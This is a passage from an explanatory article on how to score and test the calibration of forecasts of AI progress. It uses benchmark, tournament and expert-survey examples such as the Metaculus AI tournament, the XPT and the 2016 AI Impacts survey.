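A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, but a normal curve has no such limit. The wide forecast above puts 2.3% of its probability on scores over 100%. Cutting off the impossible parts and rescaling the rest would improve its log score at 72.6% only from −4.11 to −4.09. With a median of 90% the same curve would put 31% of its probability above the limit, and the forecast would make no sense. A beta curve avoids this, and so does a normal curve on the logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range:

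logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The logit scale also changes the relative size of errors. The error between 60% and 72.6% is 0.57 on the logit scale, and the error between 85% and 91% is 0.58, although the first is about twice as large on raw scores. Near the ceiling, a gain of a few points can mean that a system has eliminated a large part of its remaining failures, and the logit scale reflects this.

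The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose two people forecast single numbers, 80% and 95%, and the outcome is 89%. The CRPS of a single number equals its absolute error, so on the raw scale the errors are 9 and 6 points, and the second person does better. On the logit scale the errors are 0.70 and 0.85, and the first person does better. Du shows the same kind of reversal with forecasts of wind speed, which an energy company may prefer to grade as wind power. He also proves that differences in log score stay the same under any smooth change of scale, so the narrow forecast's lead of 0.10 at 72.6% would be the same after converting to logits.

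Raw scores are more useful for readers who want to know how many more tasks AI systems can do, and logits for readers who care how often the systems still fail. But logits are infinite at 0% and 100%, and they exaggerate small differences if errors in the benchmark's answer key keep the practical ceiling below 100%. An analyst who uses the CRPS should choose the scale before seeing the outcomes.

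Averaging raw CRPS over several benchmarks would mostly reflect the benchmarks whose scores are in the middle of their range. Waghmare and Ziegel cite work showing that the CRPS gives too much weight to cases with widely dispersed outcomes. For example, a benchmark whose best score might be anywhere from 20% to 80% can add tens of points of error, while one already at 93% can add only a few if scores keep rising.

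### Milestones that nobody has reached yet

Unlike score forecasts, date forecasts may have to be evaluated before the outcome is known. If an expert gave a distribution for when AI will reach some milestone, and AI has not reached it by the day of the evaluation, statisticians call the observation censored. It still contains some information, since we know AI did not reach the milestone before that day.

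Leaving out the open questions would bias the results. Suppose ten milestones will arrive, one a year, from 2026 to 2035. Forecasters correctly expect this pattern but don't know the order, so their median for each milestone is around the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, two milestones have arrived, both well before the median. An analyst who scored only those two would conclude that the forecasters had underestimated progress, even though they had predicted its pace correctly.

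The log score can include the open cases. If s is the evaluation date, then

score = ln f(t) if the event happened on date t, or ln(1 − F(s)) if it had not happened by s

An expert who gave a 40% chance of success by the evaluation date scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if success has not occurred by then, and one who gave 90% scores ln 0.1 = −2.30. Waghmare and Ziegel report that this rule is proper but that two popular alternatives, the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score, are not. Similarly, when an outcome falls outside a question's range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster placed beyond the limit.

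A simpler method is to convert the date forecast into the threshold form. At the end of 2027, the analyst computes an ordinary Brier score for the probability the expert gave to the event happening by then, and later events don't change that score. This ignores the rest of her distribution. The analyst should fix the date in advance, because choosing one just after the milestone is reached would favour experts who expected it early.

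Questions that can close early need similar care if forecasters may update their answers. Metaculus averages each person's score over the time a question is open. A question such as "Will AI pass 85% before 2026?" can close early only if the answer is yes. If the average stopped at an early yes, a forecaster could gain an advantage by starting near 100% and lowering her forecast later. Her high forecast would make up the whole average if a yes came early, but only a small part of it otherwise. Metaculus removes this advantage by scoring the time between an early yes and the planned closing date as zero. A forecaster who was right may therefore get a surprisingly small score.

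### Comparing people who answered different questions

Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score depends on the questions. For an event with probability q, the expected score is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. Someone who answers only easy questions can therefore beat a better forecaster who takes on hard ones. *An IRT forecasting model* makes this objection to the usual average Brier score and uses methods from educational testing to estimate forecasters' expertise and the difficulty of events together. On numeric questions, the CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, so adding a score in minutes of time horizon to one in percentage points makes no sense.

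One fix is to compare each forecaster with others on the same question. A standardised score subtracts the forecaster's score from the average and divides the result by the standard deviation of everyone's scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a normalised Brier score of this kind, with positive values for better-than-average accuracy. For single forecasts, it instead compares each one with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people. This would be useful for AI Digest's 2025 survey because it was open both before and after the o3 announcement.

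Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people say 80%, 50% and 20%, and the event happens. Their peer scores are +93, +22 and −115, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. The weakness is that a forecaster's score depends on who else forecasts. The person who said 50% would have a negative score if the third forecaster had not taken part.

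A difficulty-adjusted score tries to allow for the question itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the version for ForecastBench, which compares AI systems and people on yes-or-no questions about world events. If m is the probability implied by a prediction market, then

adjusted Brier score = (p − x)² − (m − x)² + average difficulty

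The market's squared error serves as the measure of a question's difficulty. If the market probability is 60%, the forecaster gives 80% and the event happens, her squared error is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 lower than the market's. For questions without a market, a statistical model estimates each forecaster's accuracy and each question's difficulty from all the scores together.

Such a model can compare forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as other forecasters' answers link them. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench had no questions in common, so their comparison relied entirely on other AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024.

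*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports simulations by the institute in which rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the raw Brier score. The adjustment is still imperfect, because Dominus found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. An average forecaster would therefore look better after answering mostly questions on which the market's error was high. This effect was negligible for the superforecasters' mix of questions.

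Published scores can also change while the forecasts stay the same, so only scores from the same day are comparable. For example, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average difficulty of the whole question pool had changed.

For benchmark forecasts, the data needed for these repairs would often be missing. Few benchmark questions have an active prediction market, and comparing LEAP's experts with AI Digest's respondents would require questions that both groups answered or a third group that answered both sets. Numeric forecasts also need a different adjustment. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides the weighted interval score, which combines quantile scores, by the size of the outcome. This makes scores comparable across units, but it also reduces the penalty for errors when the outcome is large, so a forecaster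 could improve her expected score by reporting a lower distribution than the one she believes.

Relative scores also hide mistakes that everyone shares. If all of AI Digest's respondents had started ten points too low on Cybench, their peer scores would still have added up to zero, and the most accurate of them would have looked skilled. Absolute errors would have shown that the whole group was too low.

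## Testing calibration with few and related questions

A poor average score can come from hard questions or from bad probabilities, so analysts test calibration separately. They use a reliability diagram for single probabilities, interval coverage for ranges, and a PIT histogram for full distributions.

### Reliability diagrams

For yes-or-no questions, the analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those between 50% and 60%. She then plots each group's average forecast against the share of the predicted events that happened. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal.

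If every question asks whether AI will pass some score, points above the diagonal mean that the events happened more often than forecasters predicted, so the forecasters underestimated progress. Overconfident forecasters produce a line that is too flat. For example, events they give a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, and events they give a 90% chance happen 75% of the time. Underconfident forecasters produce a line that is too steep.

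Each point on a reliability diagram may depend on only a few questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer will happen. In 2023, Metaculus drew a reliability diagram for its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with a 50% confidence interval around each point. About half of the intervals crossed the diagonal, which is roughly what good calibration would produce. Metaculus also simulated outcomes on the assumption that its community's average forecasts were exactly right. The simulated Brier score was worse than the real one, 0.207, nearly a quarter of the time. The forecasts were therefore compatible with good calibration, though Metaculus didn't claim they were perfectly calibrated.

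Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a way to express the diagram as one number, which is the part of the Brier score that reflects calibration:

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number in group k, p̄ₖ is the group's average forecast, and ōₖ is the share of its events that happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's error would approach zero over a very long record, but not over a short one. With 64 questions spread evenly over ten groups, from 5% to 95%, her expected error from chance alone would be about 0.026, the same as if she missed by 16 percentage points in every group.

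### Interval coverage and PIT histograms

If experts give 90% intervals for many benchmark scores, about 90% of the outcomes should land inside them. Valentin (2026) explains in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that the number of hits follows a binomial distribution if the forecasts are calibrated and the questions are independent. Too few hits suggest overconfidence, and too many suggest underconfidence.

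Intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are centred too low both produce misses, so coverage alone can't distinguish them. The probability integral transform (PIT) value also shows the direction of a miss, because it records where in the forecast distribution the outcome fell. On OSWorld, the narrow forecast's PIT value was 0.90, meaning the outcome fell at its 90th percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving a flat histogram.

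| Error | Reliability diagram | Interval coverage | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress underestimated | Points above the diagonal | Misses mostly above the interval | Tallest on the right |
| Overconfidence | Line too flat | Too few outcomes inside | U-shaped |
| Underconfidence | Line too steep | Too many outcomes inside | Hump in the middle |

LEAP's experts gave only quartiles, so an analyst can tell which of four ranges contains each outcome but not its exact PIT value. The histogram therefore has four bars, and each should hold a quarter of the outcomes if the forecasts are calibrated. Using only four bars loses little when there are few questions, because twenty outcomes spread over twenty bars would mostly show noise. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, advises choosing the number of bars carefully in small samples.

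Analysts can supplement the histogram with a formal test such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between any level and the share of PIT values below it. Running several tests makes a false alarm more likely. Valentin calculates that if a calibrated forecaster is given ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will wrongly reject the forecaster about 40% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

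Even a histogram with a clear shape can mislead. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned weather forecasters that a U shape can come from forecasts that are too high in some conditions and too low in others, even if the forecast ranges have the right width. He also showed that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrated Hamill's warning by simulating 10,000 outcomes. For each one, a forecaster picked at random from three flawed forecasts. One was too high by half a standard deviation, one was too low by the same amount, and one was 30% too wide. The histogram still looked flat, and the 50% and 90% intervals contained 50.9% and 89.5% of outcomes.

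### Opposite biases in the Metaculus tournament

Something similar happened in a real tournament on AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. He used the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records, as it stood when each question closed. He reversed the PIT values for benchmarks where a lower score is better, so that a high value always meant faster progress than expected.

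For all 69 questions together, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant departure from an even spread. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but this was compatible with no bias. Sorting the outcomes by PIT value shows how the errors cancelled out:

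| Subject | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Computing | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Research papers | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| All questions | 24 | 29 | 16 |

A calibrated forecaster would expect about 17, 35 and 17 in the bottom row, so the pooled result isn't alarming. But all 16 outcomes above 0.75 were benchmark results. An analyst who saw only the pooled histogram would have missed the bias on benchmark questions.

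One miss concerned COCO, a benchmark for detecting objects in images. Four months before the deadline, the middle half of the forecast ran from 57.32 to 57.61, which implied almost no change. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the final score was 58.70. Prieto noted that the increase didn't look large compared with earlier progress. The forecasters may have put too much weight on the current record.

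The difference between subjects is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the gap between benchmarks and each of the other subjects had a p-value below 0.01 in Prieto's regression. What the gap means for AI is less clear. Prieto considered whether AI had improved surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but he doubted that the other questions measured those effects well. The ranking of supercomputers, for instance, mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results reflect forecasting in that period, and Prieto expected forecasters to have learned from it.

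*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an earlier check that combined different kinds of AI questions, found weak evidence of the opposite, that the community expected too much progress. The mix of questions may explain part of the disagreement, since the tournament results differed so much by subject.

The tournament's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on Metaculus. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, and each extra point means twice the probability density at the outcome. A typical tournament forecast therefore had about 1.6 times the density of an even spread at the outcome, and a typical Metaculus forecast had 4.5 times.

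Harder questions may explain this gap. In a reply to Prieto, Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes, which is unusual on the site. He also questioned whether it is mediocre for about 70% of the forecasts to beat an even spread, since even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice does so only two-thirds of the time. Prieto accepted both points.

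### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for five benchmarks and three outcomes fall inside them. If she is calibrated and the questions are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five outcomes fall inside and a 33% chance that exactly four do. That leaves an 8% chance of three or fewer, so this result is only mild evidence that she is miscalibrated. Five questions could also fail to reveal poor calibration. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes in the long run still has a 53% chance of getting at least four out of five.

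If an expert's quartiles are well calibrated, half of the outcomes should fall between the first and third quartiles. With twenty questions, a two-sided test at about the 5% level would reject calibration if five or fewer outcomes, or fifteen or more, fell in that range. An expert whose ranges contain only 30% of outcomes in the long run would fail this test only 42% of the time.

Errors in single probabilities are harder still to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to every event, but such events really happen 70% of the time. The number of independent questions needed to detect this is approximately

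n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 180

The 1.96 gives a two-sided test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the error. With 50 questions, that chance would be only about 29%. The required number of questions is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap. If the events really happen 80% of the time, about 42 questions are enough, but if they happen 65% of the time, the analyst needs about 740.

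Prieto fitted a curve to the 23 resolved yes-or-no questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI and found signs of underconfidence. If the fitted slope were exactly right and there were no other bias, events given a 60% probability would have happened about 70% of the time. But with so few questions, his 95% interval ran from extreme underconfidence to almost perfect calibration.

One way to get more from a small record is to test only for the error that matters, which the analyst must choose before seeing the outcomes. When safety is at stake, Valentin recommends tests that reject only overconfidence, because excessive caution does less harm. An analyst who cares only whether 60% is too low can use a one-sided test, which reduces the number of questions needed from 180 to about 140.

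The other way is to collect full distributions. Suppose a forecaster's curves have the right width but sit half a standard deviation too low. Detecting this at the same standard would take about 51 questions by counting how many outcomes exceed her medians, but about 33 by averaging her PIT values. PIT values are more informative because they also show how far above or below the median each outcome fell.

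Showing that one forecaster is better than another also takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 resolved questions. In Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulated forecaster who knew every true probability was compared with others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 50 questions, one whose forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time.

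### When one advance moves many benchmarks

The calculations so far assume independent questions, but scores on AI benchmarks often rise together. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, improved results in mathematics and programming at the same time. When OpenAI announced o3, it reported large gains on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who hadn't expected such a model would have underestimated both scores for the same reason.

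If every pair of forecast errors has the same correlation r, then n questions provide about as much information about average bias as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent questions is 20 / 10.5, or about two. More questions of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is also two. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it can't exceed 100, so no number of such questions would match the 180 independent ones needed above. Questions about a later year are more useful because they may depend on different advances. If five years had unrelated surprises, 20 questions in each would count as about ten independent questions.

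Correlation between questions can make a calibrated forecaster look badly biased. If she forecasts 20 independent questions, there is a 2% chance that 15 or more outcomes will exceed her medians. If her errors are normally distributed and any two have a correlation of 0.5, every number of outcomes above her medians from 0 to 20 is equally likely, and the chance of 15 or more rises to 29%. An analyst who assumed independence might conclude that she tends to underestimate progress, when one good year for AI had raised many of the outcomes together.

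These correlations are between forecast errors. Scores can rise together without causing a problem. If everyone had correctly predicted o3's effects, the shared improvement would have surprised nobody. Even a good forecaster can make correlated errors. If she correctly gives a breakthrough a 20% chance and it happens, many of her PIT values will be high at once.

Correlated PIT values do indicate a mistake when the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that such one-step-ahead forecasts should have independent PIT values if they use all available information. An expert who forecasts ten benchmarks on the same day can't learn from one outcome before forecasting the next. LEAP's forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2031 also overlap, since anything that happens in 2025 can affect all three.

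The Metaculus tournament's 32 resolved benchmark questions covered only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them at two or three dates. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, was the same at all three dates, but the PIT values were 0.88, 0.35 and 0.11 because forecasters expected more progress by the later dates. The computing questions had a similar problem. Two of the worst misses were on graphics processor performance per dollar, and Prieto attributed both to the same temporary rise in prices.

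The evidence that the forecasts underestimated progress is weaker after accounting for questions that share a benchmark or index. The average PIT value over the 32 questions was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.74, which excludes the unbiased value of 0.5. Averaging the values within each benchmark or index first gives 13 results with a mean of 0.62, but the interval widens to between 0.45 and 0.79, which includes 0.5.

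The wider interval depends heavily on one benchmark, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Its final score was the lowest value the questions allowed, so its PIT values were automatically zero. Without it, the mean is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.81. Forecasters probably underestimated benchmark progress, but the evidence is weaker than 32 independent questions would provide. Even the 13 results aren't fully independent, because several of the benchmarks tested image recognition and could have benefited from the same advances.

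Dependence can also come from how an analyst constructs a forecast. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) shows that comparing many outcomes with one shared sample of past data makes their PIT values dependent, so standard tests can give misleading results. Suppose an analyst uses the gains on ten old benchmarks to forecast thirty new ones. If progress on the old benchmarks was unusually slow, all thirty forecasts will be too low.

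*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) presents three tests for related data, which combine many small comparisons while allowing for dependence between them. Such tests can prevent false alarms, but they can't supply the information that is missing because the questions are related. Hamill advised using cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. For benchmarks, this means spreading questions over several years and different kinds of ability, and treating each year or group of related benchmarks as one unit in the analysis.

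### Why more forecasters do not help

A survey with 400 respondents and one benchmark has one outcome. If 300 respondents gave medians below the final score, their errors all depend on that same result, so they aren't 300 independent signs of bias. More respondents let the organisers measure the group's opinion more precisely, but don't show how often the group's 90% intervals contain the outcome.

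Splitting one forecast into several questions has the same weakness. An analyst could calculate from an expert's distribution the probabilities that the best score will pass 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and plot all four on a reliability diagram. But a single final score decides all four answers, so one surprising result would move several points at once.

More people can still make a group's forecast more accurate. When Metaculus drew random groups of different sizes from its forecasters, larger groups generally had better Brier scores. In the AI tournament, Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, perhaps because every question already had at least 25. But checking calibration requires many separate outcomes, however large or accurate the group is. An organiser limited to 1,000 answers would learn more about calibration from 20 people each answering 50 varied questions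 than from 500 people each answering two.

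## Results of forecasts made several years ahead

Two sets of forecasts about AI made before the release of ChatGPT extended several years ahead, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute collected one set in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and AI Impacts collected the other in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

### AI questions in the 2022 tournament

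The XPT brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast first alone, then in separate online groups of experts and superforecasters, and then in merged groups, where they debated and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also wanted to reward written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

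Three of the AI questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by June 2025, more than two and a half years ahead. The benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high school competitions, MMLU, and QuALITY, a reading test on long texts. (The participants' forecasts for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* evaluates, are a separate set.) A fourth question asked in which year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened:

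| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated these figures. Each benchmark figure is probably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. It can't be the chance of that exact score, because a forecast spread over many possible scores gives very little probability to any one of them.

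On that reading, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, not 100%. For the three benchmarks, the experts' figures average 30% and the superforecasters' 12%. The experts' figure for QuALITY was 43.5%, so the result was only slightly above their median.

One way to combine the four outcomes is to multiply each group's probabilities together. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would get a product as small as the experts' about 13% of the time, and one as small as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time. The experts' results are therefore compatible with good calibration, but the superforecasters' results would be hard to explain by bad luck if the outcomes were independent.

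The Olympiad result should probably count for less than the other three. The question asked when AI would win gold, so the organisers could score it in 2025 only because AI had already won. Without this result, the chances rise to 28% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters.

The participants also expected slow growth in spending on AI, which helps explain their benchmark forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with a model by Epoch AI, which assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. In her 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra notes that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. She expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025.

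Discussion seems to have moved the experts in the wrong direction on this question. A reader who looked up the tournament's report commented under Cotra's essay that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the debate. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. The final outcome for 2030 isn't known yet, but the cost of the most expensive run so far can only rise.

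### Accuracy over all 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The institute's summary compares the groups' accuracy across all these subjects combined, so its accuracy findings are not specific to AI.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

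Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than an individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

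AI benchmark scores changed quickly, so that explanation is a reason not to apply the result directly to them. Medians may not have the same advantage there either. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that most people share, and both groups gave all four AI outcomes less than a 50% chance.

By contrast, the participants expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

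The experts were therefore more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which is consistent with the two groups' nearly equal overall scores. It also makes it harder to explain why the experts did better on AI. AI specialists may have understood their field better, or experts in general may be optimistic about the technologies they work on, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

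The number 38 also overstates the amount of separate evidence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute counts 172, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates or quantities.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, since the groups disagreed widely. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that experts in the field estimated a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters estimated 0.38%.

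This is only weak evidence that no link exists. A few dozen questions give an imprecise measure of a person's accuracy, which pulls correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, although only five experts in the field answered.

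### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay or beating the best players of the video game StarCraft. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 researchers took part and at least 24 considered each task. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, they estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

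Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed one year for a laboratory to carry out a feasible task, so he tested the probabilities that the experts had given for five and a half years ahead. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones. To get a probability for each milestone, he rounded down to the nearest one the experts had stated, and rounded anything under 10% up to 10%:

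| Probability used | Milestones | Met |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score follows from these counts:

(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 = 0.21

Levermore thought the rounding was unfair to the experts, but it seems to have made little difference, because drawing straight lines between the stated points instead gives a score of 0.22.

The experts predicted the overall pace well. Levermore estimated that their answers implied about nine milestones, close to the ten he counted. The experts were less accurate about which milestones AI would meet. Someone who knew only that the total would be ten, and so gave every milestone a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Still, the experts did better than chance, since the average score over all possible shuffles of their probabilities among the milestones is 0.27.

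Levermore also tested whether the experts would have done better if they had expected everything later or sooner. When he multiplied their times by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.27, and when he divided them by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29. He took this as slight evidence in favour of the experts' other forecasts. With straight lines instead of rounding, the scores are 0.23 for later and 0.25 for sooner, compared with 0.22 for the actual forecasts. The experts' own timing still scores best, but 32 milestones are too few for such small differences to be strong evidence.

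All of these scores depend on subjective judgments. The question was whether a laboratory could have done a task, but Levermore could check only whether one had publicly reported doing it. Laboratories had little reason to attempt some of the tasks, such as beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. His count is therefore probably too low, and his 90% interval ran from 7 to 15 milestones. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of his analysis, also leaves out GPT-4, which wasn't yet public in February 2023 but seems to have already had its full abilities.

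A single verdict on whether AI has reached a milestone can change the score noticeably. Levermore's first score was 0.19. After comments from readers, he decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a game. The StarCraft verdict did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score either way. The verdict on explaining moves raised the score by 0.025, because the experts' probability for that milestone had been rounded down to 10%. Levermore also judged that AI had not yet earned high marks for a high school essay, and reversing that verdict would raise the score to 0.24.

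The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the survey separately and decided that AI had met the essay milestone in 2023. He compared each milestone's date with the experts' median and found six errors in each direction, which suggested no bias. This comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years, or 2026, and when Alexander wrote, it was too soon for any of those milestones to be late.

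Alexander's comparison with a later survey has the same problem. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, mostly with different people, and Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new median forecasts and none later. But those medians were all 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when he made the comparison.

A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which experts had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts are calibrated, about three of 32 should eventually do so. By Alexander's grading, none of the milestones in the 2016 survey had done so, but eight in the 2022 survey already had. The 2022 experts did badly by this standard, although the eight errors are not independent. AI had met some of the milestones before the survey, including winning at poker, which the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT met five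 more about three months after the survey, although the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation, that experts partly just name a delay that sounds reasonable, also casts doubt on the good results from 2016. The typical median date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. That is halfway between the six-year shift expected if experts only named a reasonable-sounding delay and the lack of any shift expected if their dates were stable and well founded. If experts tend to say "about ten years" for any task of middling difficulty, they will look accurate when AI happens to take that long and badly wrong when it doesn't.

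Scoring the 2016 survey again could now be much more informative. Levermore could test only eight medians, but 28 of the 32 were ten years or less, and ten years had passed by mid-2026. The experts who saw the fixed-years wording also gave probabilities for the ten-year mark. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, their median probability within ten years was 27.5%, compared with 50% under the fixed-probabilities wording. The outcomes could show which wording produced better forecasts.

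### Whether the misses reveal a bias

All four AI outcomes showed faster progress than the XPT forecasters expected, which suggests bias. A low probability alone is not a mistake, and the XPT contained many unlikely events.

These four surprises may count as little more than one, because the same advance in language models could have raised all three benchmark scores and helped with the Olympiad. In the extreme case where they all had one cause, the superforecasters' average probability of 12% for the benchmark results would mean that an event with about a one-in-eight chance happened once, which is unremarkable.

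Cotra would reply that forecasters from different groups have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In her example from 2021, when the best score on MATH was about 7%, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that it would reach 52% by 2025. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts, was surprised that they were so high and doubted that his own range would have included 50%. A model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years ahead of the Hypermind forecast. The researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey then failed to anticipate ChatGPT.

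Similar errors by several groups are stronger evidence than the four XPT results alone, but the groups are less independent than they look. The Hypermind forecasters and the XPT participants predicted some of the same benchmarks. Within the XPT, superforecasters and experts debated each other before giving their final answers. The 2022 survey and the XPT both took place in the months before ChatGPT was released. When several groups make the same error about the same advance, it shows that the error was common, but it adds little evidence about how forecasters will do on the next advance.

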